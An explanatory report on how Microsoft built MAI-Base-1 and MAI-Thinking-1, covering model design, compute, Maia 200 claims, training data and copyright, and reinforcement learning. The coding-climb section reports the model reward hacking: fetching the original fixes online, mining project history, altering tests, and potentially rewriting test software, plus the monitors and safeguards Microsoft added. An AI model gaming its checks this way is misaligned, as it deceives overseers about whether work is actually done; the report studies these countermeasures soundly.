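Microsoft compares designs by either the number of operations or the training time they require. It usually counts operations, because engineers have spent years speeding up the established designs, and judging by time would make a new one look worse than it is. It uses time when it wants to know what works best on its current chips and software.

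This choice decided where to put the experts. Many MoE models have them in every layer, so Microsoft compared its alternating layout with two such designs, keeping the ratio of total to active parameters about the same:

| Design compared with the alternating layout | EG by operations | EG by time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in every layer, 8 of 384 active | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| The same, but with one of the 8 always active | 1.03 | 0.82 |

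Both designs are close to the alternating layout when compared by operations, with the second slightly ahead, but they are clearly worse when compared by time. An EG of 0.73 means that the alternating layout reaches the same loss in 73 percent of the time. The likely reason is that every MoE block sends tokens between chips twice, and these designs have twice as many MoE blocks. The result is convincing for Microsoft's situation, but it doesn't establish which layout is better in general, because the test models had at most 2.6 billion active parameters and faster communication software could narrow the gap.

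In a second experiment, Microsoft varied the number of experts while keeping eight active. Compared with 256 experts, the EG was about 1.19 with 512 and about 1.35 with 1,024. The gains were largest for general knowledge (1.41 with 1,024 experts) and smallest for languages other than English (1.13). Microsoft still chose 512, to balance quality against the cost of training and running the model. The EG is based only on operations, which extra experts barely increase, but extra experts also require more memory. With 1,024 experts, MAI-Base-1 would have had about 1.9 trillion parameters.

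MAI-Base-1 is the fifth generation of the design. EG is measured here against the second generation, which was the first that Microsoft trained on GB200 chips. The third generation had an EG of 1.40, and the fourth and fifth both had 1.69, so the fifth improved on the fourth mainly because it is larger.

### Training hardware and compute

Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200 GPUs at a single site and names Phoenix, Arizona, as the main location for training the model. Each rack holds 72 GPUs with very fast connections between them. Microsoft uses 64 of the GPUs and keeps the rest as spares. Each MoE block has 512 experts, eight on each of the 64 GPUs, so tokens never leave the rack to reach an expert.

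The main training run covered 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code. Two shorter stages then extended the context window. The first used 3.4 trillion tokens and the same number of GPUs as the main run to extend it from 16,384 tokens to 65,536. The second used 150 billion tokens and half as many GPUs to extend it to 262,144. The largest reinforcement learning run later used 4,864 of the newer GB300 GPUs.

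A standard rule of thumb puts the computation for pre-training at 6·N·D, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 stands for two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The estimate for MAI-Base-1 is

6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The two later stages add about 12 percent. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial models on the ladder and the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

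Microsoft's operating figures support this estimate. Microsoft reports that the run lost 51 hours, or 10 percent of its duration, to faults, restarts and slow periods, which implies a total of about 510 hours (three weeks). Each GPU ran at about 20 percent of its rated speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over the 459 productive hours, the GPUs together performed about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is within a tenth of the estimate.

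At 20 percent, four fifths of the rated capacity went unused, even after more than twenty rounds of optimisation. The sparse design is partly responsible. When Microsoft introduced the smaller, more numerous experts in the fourth generation, the figure fell from 22 to 16 percent before engineers brought it back to 20. Microsoft also gave up some speed so that two training runs with the same settings and hardware produce identical models, which makes faults easier to trace.

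Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on about 865 tokens per active parameter, well above the range of around 100 to 200 that it considers most economical for training. A larger model could have reached the same loss with less training but would have cost more to run for every request. This tradeoff makes sense for a company that expects to answer a very large number of requests.

### What the Maia 200 figures compare

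Microsoft designed its Maia 200 chip to run finished models, and it trained MAI-Base-1 on NVIDIA hardware. Microsoft makes two claims about Maia 200's efficiency that are easy to confuse.

The first claim is that Maia 200 delivers 30 percent better performance per dollar. Microsoft made it in January 2026, more than four months before announcing MAI-Thinking-1, so it isn't a measurement of this model. The comparison is with "the latest generation hardware in our fleet", and Microsoft doesn't name the chip. On its earnings call that month, Microsoft described the gain as over 30 percent in total cost of ownership, but on the next quarter's call it said over 30 percent in tokens per dollar. These aren't necessarily the same. Getting 30 percent more tokens per dollar makes each token 23 percent cheaper, while cutting costs by 30 percent would yield 43 percent more tokens per dollar.

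The second claim does concern MAI-Thinking-1. According to the technical report, Microsoft ran the model on Maia 200 and on GB200 hardware with the same power budget per rack, and Maia produced over 40 percent more tokens. The figure of 1.4 times the performance per watt comes from this comparison. At that ratio, each token takes about 29 percent less electricity, though electricity is only part of the cost of running a model.

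The 1.3 and 1.4 figures can't be multiplied to show that Maia is 1.8 times as efficient, because one is per dollar and the other per watt, and the comparison hardware may differ too. Listeners could easily make that mistake, because Suleyman presented the second gain as coming on top of the first in his Build keynote, which Microsoft AI published.

The claim about power is plausible. On paper, the two chips are about equally fast, at roughly 10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second each, and Maia reads its memory slightly more slowly, at 7 terabytes per second against 8. Its advantage therefore probably comes from using less power. But both figures are Microsoft's own, and Microsoft gives the 40 percent without stating the length of the prompts, the number of simultaneous users or how fast each user received an answer. Any of these can change the comparison considerably. GB200 is also no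 longer NVIDIA's newest hardware, and Microsoft already uses its successor, GB300.

Microsoft told investors that Maia 200 was running both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own by July. It didn't say whether MAI-Thinking-1 was among them, so Foundry customers can't assume their requests run on the more efficient chip.

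## What it was trained on and what "clean data" means

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 mostly on public code and text from the web. More than half of its 30 trillion pre-training tokens are code, nearly all from public projects on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Microsoft calls its data "clean", which fairly describes how heavily it filtered the text but doesn't mean that the people who wrote the text agreed to its use.

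### From web page to training text

Most of the web pages come from Microsoft's crawler, a program that follows links and downloads the pages it finds. According to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the crawler was Bingbot, which also collects pages for Bing search, and it gathered the data between February 2024 and December 2025.

A web page arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display it, so the first step is to separate the text from the menus, headers and footers. Microsoft used an open-source extraction tool for most pages, but it doesn't always preserve equations and program code. So for scientific and programming pages, Microsoft went back to the original HTML, split it into sections and had a language model decide which to keep. The model couldn't add any words. For Wikipedia, Microsoft kept the raw source text, which is about three times as long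 as a stripped-down version but gave better results.

Filtering and the removal of duplicates then cut the number of pages by more than four fifths:

| Step | Pages left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Crawl and extract the text | 1,200 |
| Remove blocked sites (such as adult and piracy sites), pages that break Microsoft's policies, and overlap with the PDF collection | 794 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 423 |
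| Remove near-duplicates | 190 |

Microsoft also ran its own detector for AI-written text on the pages, inspected sites by hand, and removed sites that had a lot of it.

About 73 billion of the remaining pages were in English. Microsoft scored them on qualities such as accuracy, writing and educational value, dropped the lowest 70 percent, and applied further rules based on word counts and punctuation. This left 4.6 billion general English pages. Microsoft used separate filters for scientific and programming pages, because ordinary quality rules tend to reject pages full of numbers and symbols.

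Microsoft put Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, through the same process. It started with about 300 billion pages and kept 24.2 billion, of which 2.8 billion passed the quality filters for general English text. It also kept 620 million PDFs from a separate collection of about 10 billion and converted them to text with Azure's document-recognition service.

The GitHub data consists of files, commits and pull requests. Microsoft grouped the files by project. Commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code, make up 4.5 trillion of the about 7 trillion tokens. Pull requests are proposed changes together with the discussion about them. For commits and pull requests, the model is given the files as they were before the change and is trained to predict only the change and, for pull requests, the discussion. This is close to what a coding assistant has to do, since it usually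 edits existing code.

### Duplicates and leaked test questions

Microsoft worked so hard to remove duplicates because a model that reads the same passage many times tends to memorise it instead of learning something more general. Large models with many experts memorise especially well. In Microsoft's experiments, removing repeated text improved both the pre-training measurements and later results on reasoning tests.

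Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short code from each page's text and removes pages whose codes match. Near-copies, such as a news story that another site has reprinted with a new headline, are harder. One way to measure how similar two pages are is to list the short word sequences in each and calculate

J = (sequences that appear in both pages) / (sequences that appear in either page).

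If two pages contain 100 different sequences between them and share 90, J is 0.9. Microsoft's threshold is 0.8. The 423 billion pages form about 9 × 10²² pairs, far too many to compare one by one, so Microsoft uses a shortcut called MinHash. A formula gives every sequence a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. The smallest number across both pages is equally likely to belong to any of their sequences, so the chance that the two pages have the same smallest number is J. Repeating this with many formulas gives each page a short fingerprint, and the program has to compare only pages whose fingerprints partly match.

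This method misses some kinds of repetition. A calculator site may have millions of pages that differ only in their numbers, so Microsoft reduced such pages to their most common words before comparing them. Thousands of students also independently write almost the same solution to a programming exercise. To find these solutions, Microsoft used a small model that turns each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then kept only a few documents from each group with similar lists.

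Finally, Microsoft ranked its datasets, and when the same document appeared in two, it kept only the copy in the higher-ranked one. As a result, a dataset may look useless only because its best documents also appeared in a higher-ranked one and were removed as duplicates.

Leaked test questions are a related problem. Researchers often post benchmark questions on GitHub, usually with the answers, and a model trained on them can score well without being able to solve the problems. Microsoft removed everything from Hugging Face and sites that copy it from the training data. It also searched all its data for passages that largely matched test questions, and removed every pull request used in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Microsoft says these methods are imperfect. In its experiments, data meant to improve coding sometimes also raised scores on obscure general-knowledge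 questions, which it attributes to leaked tests. This is one reason it relies on private tests during development.

### The mixture

Microsoft had about 29 trillion unique tokens after this work and trained on 30 trillion. The two totals are close, but Microsoft used some sources several times and left others mostly unread:

| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Average times seen | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of training |
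|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 2.22 | 16.4 | 54.6% |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 2.17 | 4.7 | 15.8% |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 5.28 | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.9 | 3.1% |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 0.53 | 1.4 | 4.7% |
| Other web text | 8.1 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 14.9% |
| Other text in languages besides English | 8.1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1.6% |

Good mathematical text is scarce, so Microsoft repeated it more than five times on average, with a limit of eight repeats for any dataset. Microsoft used only about half of its ordinary web text, which is plentiful.

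Microsoft chose these proportions to minimise the loss on the same code-heavy private tests that guided the network's design. A company that wanted a model for general conversation would probably have chosen a different mixture. When Microsoft compared small models trained on different mixtures, those with more PDFs and more scientific and mathematical web pages did better on graduate-level physics, while extra code didn't seem to help.

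The last row understates how much of the text is in other languages, because Microsoft counted a French physics page, for example, as science. Its scientific web pages contain slightly more text in other languages (760 billion tokens) than in English (680 billion). In the data summary, Microsoft describes the training text as primarily English and names twelve other languages, including German, Spanish, Hindi and Hungarian. It lists Vietnamese among those with limited coverage and doesn't mention Finnish. The summary is only a rough guide for a customer who needs one of these languages, since it doesn't cover how well the model handles them.

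Mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens from the same collection. Microsoft raised the share of science and mathematics from 21 to 35 percent, kept code at 55 percent and left 10 percent for everything else. It also selected for quality, for instance by favouring PDFs that work through an argument or analysis over those that only state facts.

Mid-training used no new text, so there was a risk that the model would memorise text it had already been trained on several times. Microsoft estimated this risk for each source by checking how much of the model's recent improvement came from tokens it already predicted with a probability above 99 percent. Microsoft then set stricter limits on repeating the sources where this share was highest.

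### How small-scale tests misled Microsoft

Microsoft compares mixtures of training data on small models, as it does network designs. It had assumed that the best mixture for small models would also be best for a large model, but an experiment with an earlier generation of its models showed that this isn't always true.

Microsoft prepared two pre-training mixtures from the same sources to see how the mixture affects later reinforcement learning in coding and science. One was about 50 percent code, and the other had much more science, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In models with 5 billion active parameters, the STEM-heavy mixture did better on private STEM tests, as expected.

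Microsoft then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, changing only the data mixture. The STEM-heavy model again led on STEM at first, but the code-heavy model caught up midway through training and finished ahead in those subjects.

Microsoft's explanation centres on two sources of good STEM text with more near-duplicates and less variety than the rest. They made up 11.8 percent of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the code-heavy one. At 20 trillion tokens, that is about 2.4 trillion versus 60 billion. Microsoft thinks this repetitive text helped the smaller model a great deal but helped the larger one less.

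This is plausible and fits Microsoft's finding that repetition hurts larger models more, but the company calls it a hypothesis. It reports no third run without the two sources, and the mixtures also differed in other ways. Code itself may help a large model with science more than it helps a small one. Microsoft also trained only one pair of large models. Each run required about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6·N·D rule, so the pair took almost as much computation as MAI-Base-1's main training run, which is probably why Microsoft didn't repeat the experiment.

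If the explanation is right, small tests favour sources that are good but repetitive, because a small model on a short run stops before the repetition does much harm. With the large models, the ranking changed during a single pair of runs, so the length of training matters as well as model size.

Microsoft has changed its methods in response. It now compares each mixture's results across several rungs of its scaling ladder. In the small tests, it also shrinks each data source so that the data repeats about as often as it would in the full run. To choose the final mixture, Microsoft divided the data into about ten categories and alternated between adjusting the proportions within categories and between them. It then trained the best few mixtures with about 2.8 times as much computation, and this time the same mixture remained the best.

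That last check is reassuring but not very strong. Going from 5 to 23 billion active parameters, with the same number of tokens per parameter, takes about 21 times as much computation. A reversal like the earlier one could still have happened at a scale between Microsoft's final tests and the full-sized model.

### How recent its knowledge is

In its model card, Microsoft AI gives July 2025 as the training cut-off. The technical report has a different date for each source, and none of them is July 2025:

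- public GitHub code: June 2025
- web pages: September 2025
- PDFs from the web: December 2025
- books and journals: March 2026

So the model may know about a discovery published in a journal in early 2026 but not about a software library released in July 2025. Its knowledge of the last few months before each cutoff date is probably thin too, because people keep writing about events long after they happen. The June 2025 date matters most to programmers, since code is the model's main subject. Their safest option is to supply the documentation for anything newer.

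Microsoft writes in the data summary that it collected some training data as late as July 2026, a month after it announced the model. It may have trained the model further before the August preview, but the version number in the catalogue still dates from June. The summary also lists images for vision tasks among the training data, although the model is text-only, so Microsoft may have copied some of the wording from another model's summary.

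### Other models' part in pre-training

Microsoft's claim to have avoided distillation is broader for pre-training than for the finished model, because the company says it added no text written by any language model, including its own, to the pre-training data. Nothing in its account of the data contradicts this, although other models did help choose the text.

Two of these were Qwen models from Alibaba. The smaller one produced the lists of numbers that Microsoft used to find documents with similar meanings and to sort web pages by topic and quality. The larger one graded web pages about programming, using instructions that Microsoft had tuned on about 2,000 human ratings. Those pages contain 233 billion tokens, equal to about 3 percent of the whole code collection. Alibaba's models had some influence on MAI-Base-1's training data, but this wasn't distillation because they didn't supply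 answers for it to imitate.

Some model-written text almost certainly got into the training data by accident. Microsoft says only that it makes an effort to remove such text, and it gathered its web pages between 2024 and 2025, when AI-written pages were already common. The larger gap is probably in code, because Microsoft describes screening web pages for AI-written text but lists no similar step for GitHub. Its filter for "generated code" removes files that ordinary programming tools produce automatically. By June 2025 many programmers were using AI assistants, including Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot, which ran largely on other companies' models. MAI-Base-1 must have learned from some code written with these assistants, as any model trained on recent public code would. That is far from deliberate distillation, but a model trained with "no distillation" can still be influenced by other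 models.

### From "commercially licensed" to "traceable"

When Microsoft announced the model on 2 June, it described the training data as "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed", which the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the same day. By 8 June, Microsoft AI had changed this to "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade". Microsoft AI gave no reason for the change on the updated page and was still using the new wording in August.

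Willison initially wondered whether Microsoft's new models might be the first useful coding models trained without an unlicensed copy of the web. After reading the technical report, he concluded that they were not. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* accused Microsoft of doing what every other AI company does while marketing the result as especially clean.

They were right about the original claim. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* points out that Common Crawl's terms grant no rights to the pages it stores. Public code on GitHub can still come with conditions, such as crediting the author or publishing any derived program under the same licence. Microsoft lists filters for the type, length and quality of code files but none for their licences. In the data summary, Microsoft answers "yes" to whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark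 or patent.

Microsoft acquired commercially licensed books and journals from various providers, sometimes through direct agreements with publishers, and these make up 3.1 percent of training. Other rows of the table may also include licensed material. But public GitHub code alone accounts for roughly half of the total, so *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* overstates the licensed share when it describes the pre-training data as primarily licensed, unless it is counting open-source licences.

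The newer word, "traceable", is easier to defend. Microsoft processed every source itself and used no ready-made training datasets, so it can probably tell where a given document came from. Customers can't, because Microsoft withholds the full list of sources for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons" and its contracts with data suppliers are confidential. The data summary names GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, but otherwise describes only types of website, such as news outlets, document-sharing services and creative-writing communities.

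Microsoft's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site's owner doesn't want crawled, and similar instructions inside individual pages. Microsoft also says it excluded material behind paywalls and passwords, and sites on the US government's list of notorious piracy markets.

But these measures mostly leave it to the owner to object, which The Decoder compares to treating an unlocked door as consent to a break-in. They also do little for a writer whose article someone else has reposted on a site that allows crawling.

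Whether this is legally enough depends on the jurisdiction. In the United States, The Decoder notes, Microsoft is probably relying on fair use, and courts haven't settled how far fair use covers AI training. European Union copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but owners can opt out, so robots.txt has more legal weight there. Microsoft has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits it to respecting such opt-outs.

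Microsoft says it used no private customer data in pre-training except where users had opted in or an agreement allowed it. In later stages of training, it used conversations from the consumer version of Copilot, except those of users who had opted out, and filtered out identifying information first. It didn't train on conversations with MAI-Thinking-1 itself.

### What this means for a buyer worried about copyright

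A buyer can reasonably conclude that Microsoft avoided known piracy sites, honoured opt-outs and paid for some of its text, but not that all or most copyright owners gave permission. Buyers also have no way to check whether a particular book or program is in the data.

Owners who object to the training itself would most likely sue Microsoft. The customer's more direct risk is publishing a protected passage or piece of code that the model has reproduced. Removing duplicates should make this less likely, because models are most likely to repeat text they were trained on many times. Microsoft removed them mainly to improve the model, but this may help a cautious buyer more than calling the data "clean". Some risk remains, since Microsoft still trained the model on the average piece of code more than twice.

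For some of its AI products, Microsoft takes on part of this risk through its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over what the AI writes. In return, customers must meet conditions, which Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists for products whose instructions customers can change. These include instructing the model not to infringe copyright, testing for copied material, and keeping the test results.

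MAI-Thinking-1 is probably not covered. The promise applies only to a "Covered Product". *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by the independent licensing consultants SAMexpert, describes this as an eligible Azure OpenAI model or "any Copilot", and MAI-Thinking-1 on Foundry is neither. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes*, a log of revisions to its product terms, shows that Microsoft clarified the definition in August but lists no addition of the MAI models by 15 November.

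Customers in the private preview were probably not covered either, because Microsoft's current terms for Azure previews exclude private previews from the commitment. Those terms don't have the same exclusion for public previews, but the commitment would still apply only if the model is a Covered Product.

On Foundry, Microsoft will defend customers over the output of eligible OpenAI models but apparently not over the output of MAI-Thinking-1, even though it advertises its own model for the origin of its data. Someone who uses MAI-Thinking-1 inside a Copilot product may be protected, since Microsoft's commitment covers Copilot. A company that needs this protection on Foundry should get Microsoft's written confirmation before it publishes or sells what the model writes.

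## How reinforcement learning taught it to reason and act

After pre-training and mid-training, MAI-Base-1 could continue a page of mathematics or a file of code, but Microsoft had not yet trained it to work through a problem before answering. Microsoft used reinforcement learning (RL) to teach it this. It trained three copies of the model separately, in long runs it calls climbs: one on science, mathematics and competitive programming, one on software engineering and tool use, and one on helpfulness and safety. It then merged the three copies into MAI-Thinking-1.

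### Starting without examples of reasoning

The quickest way to make a reasoning model is to fine-tune a base model on another reasoning model's chains of thought. Fine-tuning uses the same next-token training as pre-training, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Microsoft had ruled out this kind of distillation from other developers' models, and it had not yet built a reasoning model from scratch that it could use instead.

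The first STEM climb therefore began with a short prompt describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers. The prompt stopped where the thinking should start. MAI-Base-1 continued this text as it would any other, and RL reinforced the continuations that ended in right answers. The prompt's wording comes from DeepSeek's work on its R1 model, and DeepSeek also developed the basic learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Using these published methods is consistent with Microsoft's claim to have avoided distillation, which covers only the use of other models' outputs.

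RL can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, because if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. The approach therefore depended on pre-training on a large amount of code and science, which let the base model solve some problems before RL began.

### How a group of attempts becomes an update

For each problem, the model first makes 16 attempts. If between 1 and 12 succeed, it continues to a full group of 128; otherwise, the system drops the problem. The system then keeps only groups in which 10 to 80 percent of attempts succeeded, because comparing attempts teaches the model little when nearly all are right or nearly all are wrong.

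In its technical report, Microsoft gives this formula for the reward, R, with the weights it typically used:

R = R_task + 0.5 × R_lang − 0.25 × R_len

R_task is the task score, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_lang starts at 1 and falls by 0.005 for every non-English word in the chain of thought. R_len is the attempt's length as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by ρ, the share of attempts that solved the problem.

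In an invented example, a group consists of four attempts at one mathematics problem, with a maximum length of 32,000 tokens. Two are right, so ρ is 0.5.

| Attempt | Answer | Tokens | Non-English words | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 8,000 | 0 | 1.469 | 1.06 |
| 2 | right | 24,000 | 0 | 1.406 | 0.94 |
| 3 | wrong | 16,000 | 0 | 0.438 | −0.90 |
| 4 | wrong | 16,000 | 40 | 0.338 | −1.09 |

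For attempt 1, R_len is 0.5 × 8,000/32,000 = 0.125, so the reward is 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.125 = 1.469. The advantage measures how much better an attempt is than the rest of its group, and equals the reward minus the group's average (0.913), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.527), a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The right answers get much higher advantages than the wrong ones, and the short right answer gets a slightly higher advantage than the long one.

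The length penalty takes away more reward on easier problems. For equally long attempts, it is eight times as large on a problem that 80 percent of attempts solve as on one that 10 percent solve. This encourages the model to be brief on easy problems and leaves it room to think on hard ones.

The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ min(rᵢₜ × Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) ]

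- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- E means the average over problems and groups of attempts.
- i numbers the attempts in a group, t numbers the tokens in an attempt, and N is the total number of tokens in the group.
- Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i.
- rᵢₜ is the probability that the current model gives to a token, divided by the probability the token had when the model wrote the attempt.
- clip replaces a value outside the two limits with the nearer limit, and ε sets how far apart the limits are.

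Suppose a token in attempt 1 had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it and now has 0.15. Then r is 1.5, and because A is positive, raising the probability further increases J. Without a limit, training could make the token almost certain based on a single group. Microsoft sets ε to 0.6 and replaces the upper limit with 1/(1 − ε) + k, where k varies between 0 and 2.5. This puts the upper limit between 2.5 and 5, so raising this token's probability stops increasing J once the probability reaches a value between 0.25 and 0.50.

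All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so an unnecessary step in a right answer gets as much credit as the decisive one. Training comes to favor useful steps only over many attempts, because they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

### Keeping a run stable for thousands of updates

During a long training run, a model can settle on one way of writing and stop finding new solutions, or drift towards random text. Microsoft monitors this through entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. The target entropy is 0.3, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 91 and 9 percent. After each update, the system raises k by 0.25 if entropy is too low and lowers it by 0.25 if entropy is too high. A higher k lets unlikely tokens from successful attempts gain probability faster. Microsoft found that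 this worked better than adding an entropy reward to the objective.

The clipping formula also doesn't limit r when a token in a failed attempt has since become much more likely. In that case r is large and A is negative, so the formula uses the unclipped term. A few such tokens can dominate an update and wreck the model, so Microsoft caps r at 50 in every case.

Another difficulty is that the model may have changed by the time training uses an attempt, because Microsoft generates attempts and updates the model at the same time to keep its chips busy. In the largest run, 4,096 chips generated attempts and 768 computed updates. The chips generating attempts receive new parameters after every five updates, and the system discards attempts more than 40 updates out of date. Long attempts, usually at the hardest problems, are the most out of date, so Microsoft made each update about 10 percent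 smaller when it allowed longer attempts.

The two sets of chips also run different software, which can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Over tens of thousands of tokens, these differences distort r, which should reflect only what training has changed. Microsoft took several steps to keep the calculations in line:

- Both sides use 16-bit numbers, because less precise formats were less stable.
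- The system records which experts the router chose while the model was writing, and uses the same experts in training.
- The model writes only with tokens from the most likely 97 percent of the probability, and training ignores the tokens this rule excluded. Without this last step, a run could fall apart within a few updates.

The reward for English also helps with stability. As chains of thought grew longer, foreign words began to appear in them, and when this happened, the two sets of probabilities drifted further apart. The reward applies to the chain of thought whatever language the question is in, so the model may well reason in English when a customer asks in French.

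Microsoft repeatedly doubled the maximum length, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. A weak model rarely benefits from a very long chain of thought, so the shorter limits saved a great deal of computing early on.

### Self-distillation

Microsoft found that returning to a saved copy of the model after a run collapsed often failed, because the fault was already in the parameters many updates before the scores fell. It used self-distillation instead, fine-tuning a fresh mid-trained model on attempts from the failed run and continuing RL from there. The new model learned the reasoning without inheriting the damaged parameters.

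The same method let Microsoft transfer its progress to newer base models, replace the starting prompt with the model's normal chat format, and remove attempts that had earned their reward by cheating.

About a million attempts were enough for the new model to match the old one. Using many more could have narrowed the range of things the model would try, leaving RL less to explore. Attempts from several late stages of a climb worked better than attempts from the final version alone, probably because they were more varied.

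More surprisingly, including attempts with wrong final answers in the fine-tuning data made little difference. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly teaches a way of working, and the later RL does more to make the answers right. Microsoft still kept only the successful attempts, since it had far more than a million of them.

### The STEM climb

The STEM training run was the longest of the three. Microsoft assembled more than 5 million problems from textbooks, academic PDFs, forums, competition archives and commercial suppliers. About 58 percent are mathematics, 13 percent physics and 11 percent chemistry. A language model identified the questions and answers in each document and matched exercises with solutions printed elsewhere, such as at the back of a book.

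Only the final answer counts towards success, so an attempt that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still earns the full task reward. Software can check whether two formulas are equivalent, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, and an AI judge can compare answers that are harder to check.

A third of the problems were originally proofs, which are difficult to grade without a stronger AI judge. Microsoft rewrote them as questions with a definite answer. It did the same with most multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option. The model has therefore practiced finding answers much more than writing proofs, so its proofs may be less reliable than its answers.

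Textbooks also contain mistakes. When Microsoft's strongest solver rarely reached the printed answer, a judge compared that answer with the solver's most common one, without knowing which was which. If the judge preferred the solver's answer, Microsoft dropped the problem. This removed errors, but it probably also removed some hard problems that both the solver and the judge got wrong.

Microsoft collected 160,000 competitive programming problems in a dataset that supports 17 programming languages. A grader runs each program against test cases, with limits on time and memory. Microsoft first confirmed that known solutions passed the tests.

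Microsoft doesn't name the AI judge it used during reinforcement learning, though its default judge for grading the model on STEM benchmarks was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In its data summary, Microsoft says no publicly available general-purpose model wrote text for "direct training". An outside model could still have graded answers or rewritten questions. But comparing an answer with a reference solution passes on very little of the judge's own reasoning, so the judge's influence would be much weaker than in distillation.

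Microsoft tracked the model's progress on AIME 2025 and a set of hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. It describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points, so each further point takes more training than the last.

The curve combines several runs. Scores fell suddenly when runs collapsed, and Microsoft restarted with self-distillation and switched to newer base models. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better pre-training and mid-training, and the curve doesn't separate this from the effect of RL.

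### The coding climb

In the coding climb, an attempt is a series of actions in a software project. Microsoft gives the model a description of a problem and a private copy of the project in a container, an isolated environment with all the software the project needs. The model has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It writes reasoning and a command, the system runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues. The attempt ends when the model stops calling tools or runs out of time, steps or context. A grader then scores the whole attempt, and every token the model wrote receives the same advantage.

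Microsoft takes the problems from real pull requests, because many include both a fix and a test for it. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and a contributor submits a fix with a new test for that date. Microsoft runs the project's tests, including the new one, without the fix, and the new test fails. It then adds the fix and runs them again, and the new test passes. To earn the task reward, the model must write its own fix that makes this hidden test pass without breaking any test that passed both times.

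Most pull requests did not survive the selection:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests on GitHub | 102 million |
| Accepted by the project, with fewer than 15 changed files, changes to both code and tests, and a linked issue | 4.87 million |
| An AI agent managed to build a working container | 2.08 million |
| At least one test failed before the repair and passed after it | 745,452 |
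| The container and grader passed further checks | 265,617 |

In the last stage, Microsoft checked several times in its training system that the tests failed with an empty repair and passed with the original one. It also removed projects whose test results varied between runs. The remaining problems come from 94,044 projects.

Many problem descriptions were too vague to use. Some said little more than "fix things", so the model would have had to guess what the hidden tests required. An AI agent rewrote the poor descriptions after inspecting each project and its tests. This makes the reward fairer, but it may also make the training problems clearer than many real users' requests. Microsoft also generated new problems and tests for some working containers that had failed its quality checks.

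The model found ways to cheat. It could look up the original repair online because the projects are public, so Microsoft blocked or restricted internet access. It also searched the project's history for the repair, so Microsoft deleted all history after the date of the problem. In some attempts it altered the tests, so the system restores the test files before grading.

This still doesn't stop every trick. For example, a model can change the testing software so that a wrong result counts as equal to the right one. Microsoft uses AI monitors to look for such cases and keeps adding safeguards. Developers who use the model as a coding agent should also check any change it makes to tests or testing tools.

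Microsoft also trained the model on more general tool use, such as booking travel and managing stock. The company generated more than 150 simulated services with about 130,000 tasks. A grader can check whether the service's database ends up in the right state. Some tasks include tools the model doesn't need, to discourage unnecessary calls.

Mixing STEM problems into the reinforcement learning on coding made training more stable and improved the model's results on coding and tool use. Practice with tools neither helped nor hurt its results on STEM questions. Microsoft tracked progress in coding with SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

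In its June model card, Microsoft AI advertises a much larger number, "8M+ RLE environments", apparently meaning reinforcement learning environments. It lists the figure under coding, so readers could easily mistake it for 8 million software projects. The technical report's totals for STEM, programming, pull requests and tool use add up to about 5.6 million, nearly all of them STEM questions. Generated coding problems might account for some of the difference. The 265,617 verified pull requests better indicate how much the model trained on real software.

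### How its reasoning changed

Microsoft published pairs of chains of thought from weaker and stronger versions of the model. One pair concerns a question from AIME 2024 about the function

f(x) = (x − 18)(x − 72)(x − 98)(x − k)/x

for positive x. Exactly three positive values of k make the function reach its minimum at two different points, and the question asks for their sum.

Both versions set up the algebra in much the same way, but the weaker one then guessed that the two points were among the visible numbers 18, 72 and 98. This gave it k = 40 and k = 152, and it added 512 to reach 704. The stronger version derived four candidates, 8, 32, 200 and 512, and calculated the two points for each. For 512, one of the points is negative, so it rejected that value and added the other three to get the correct answer, 240.

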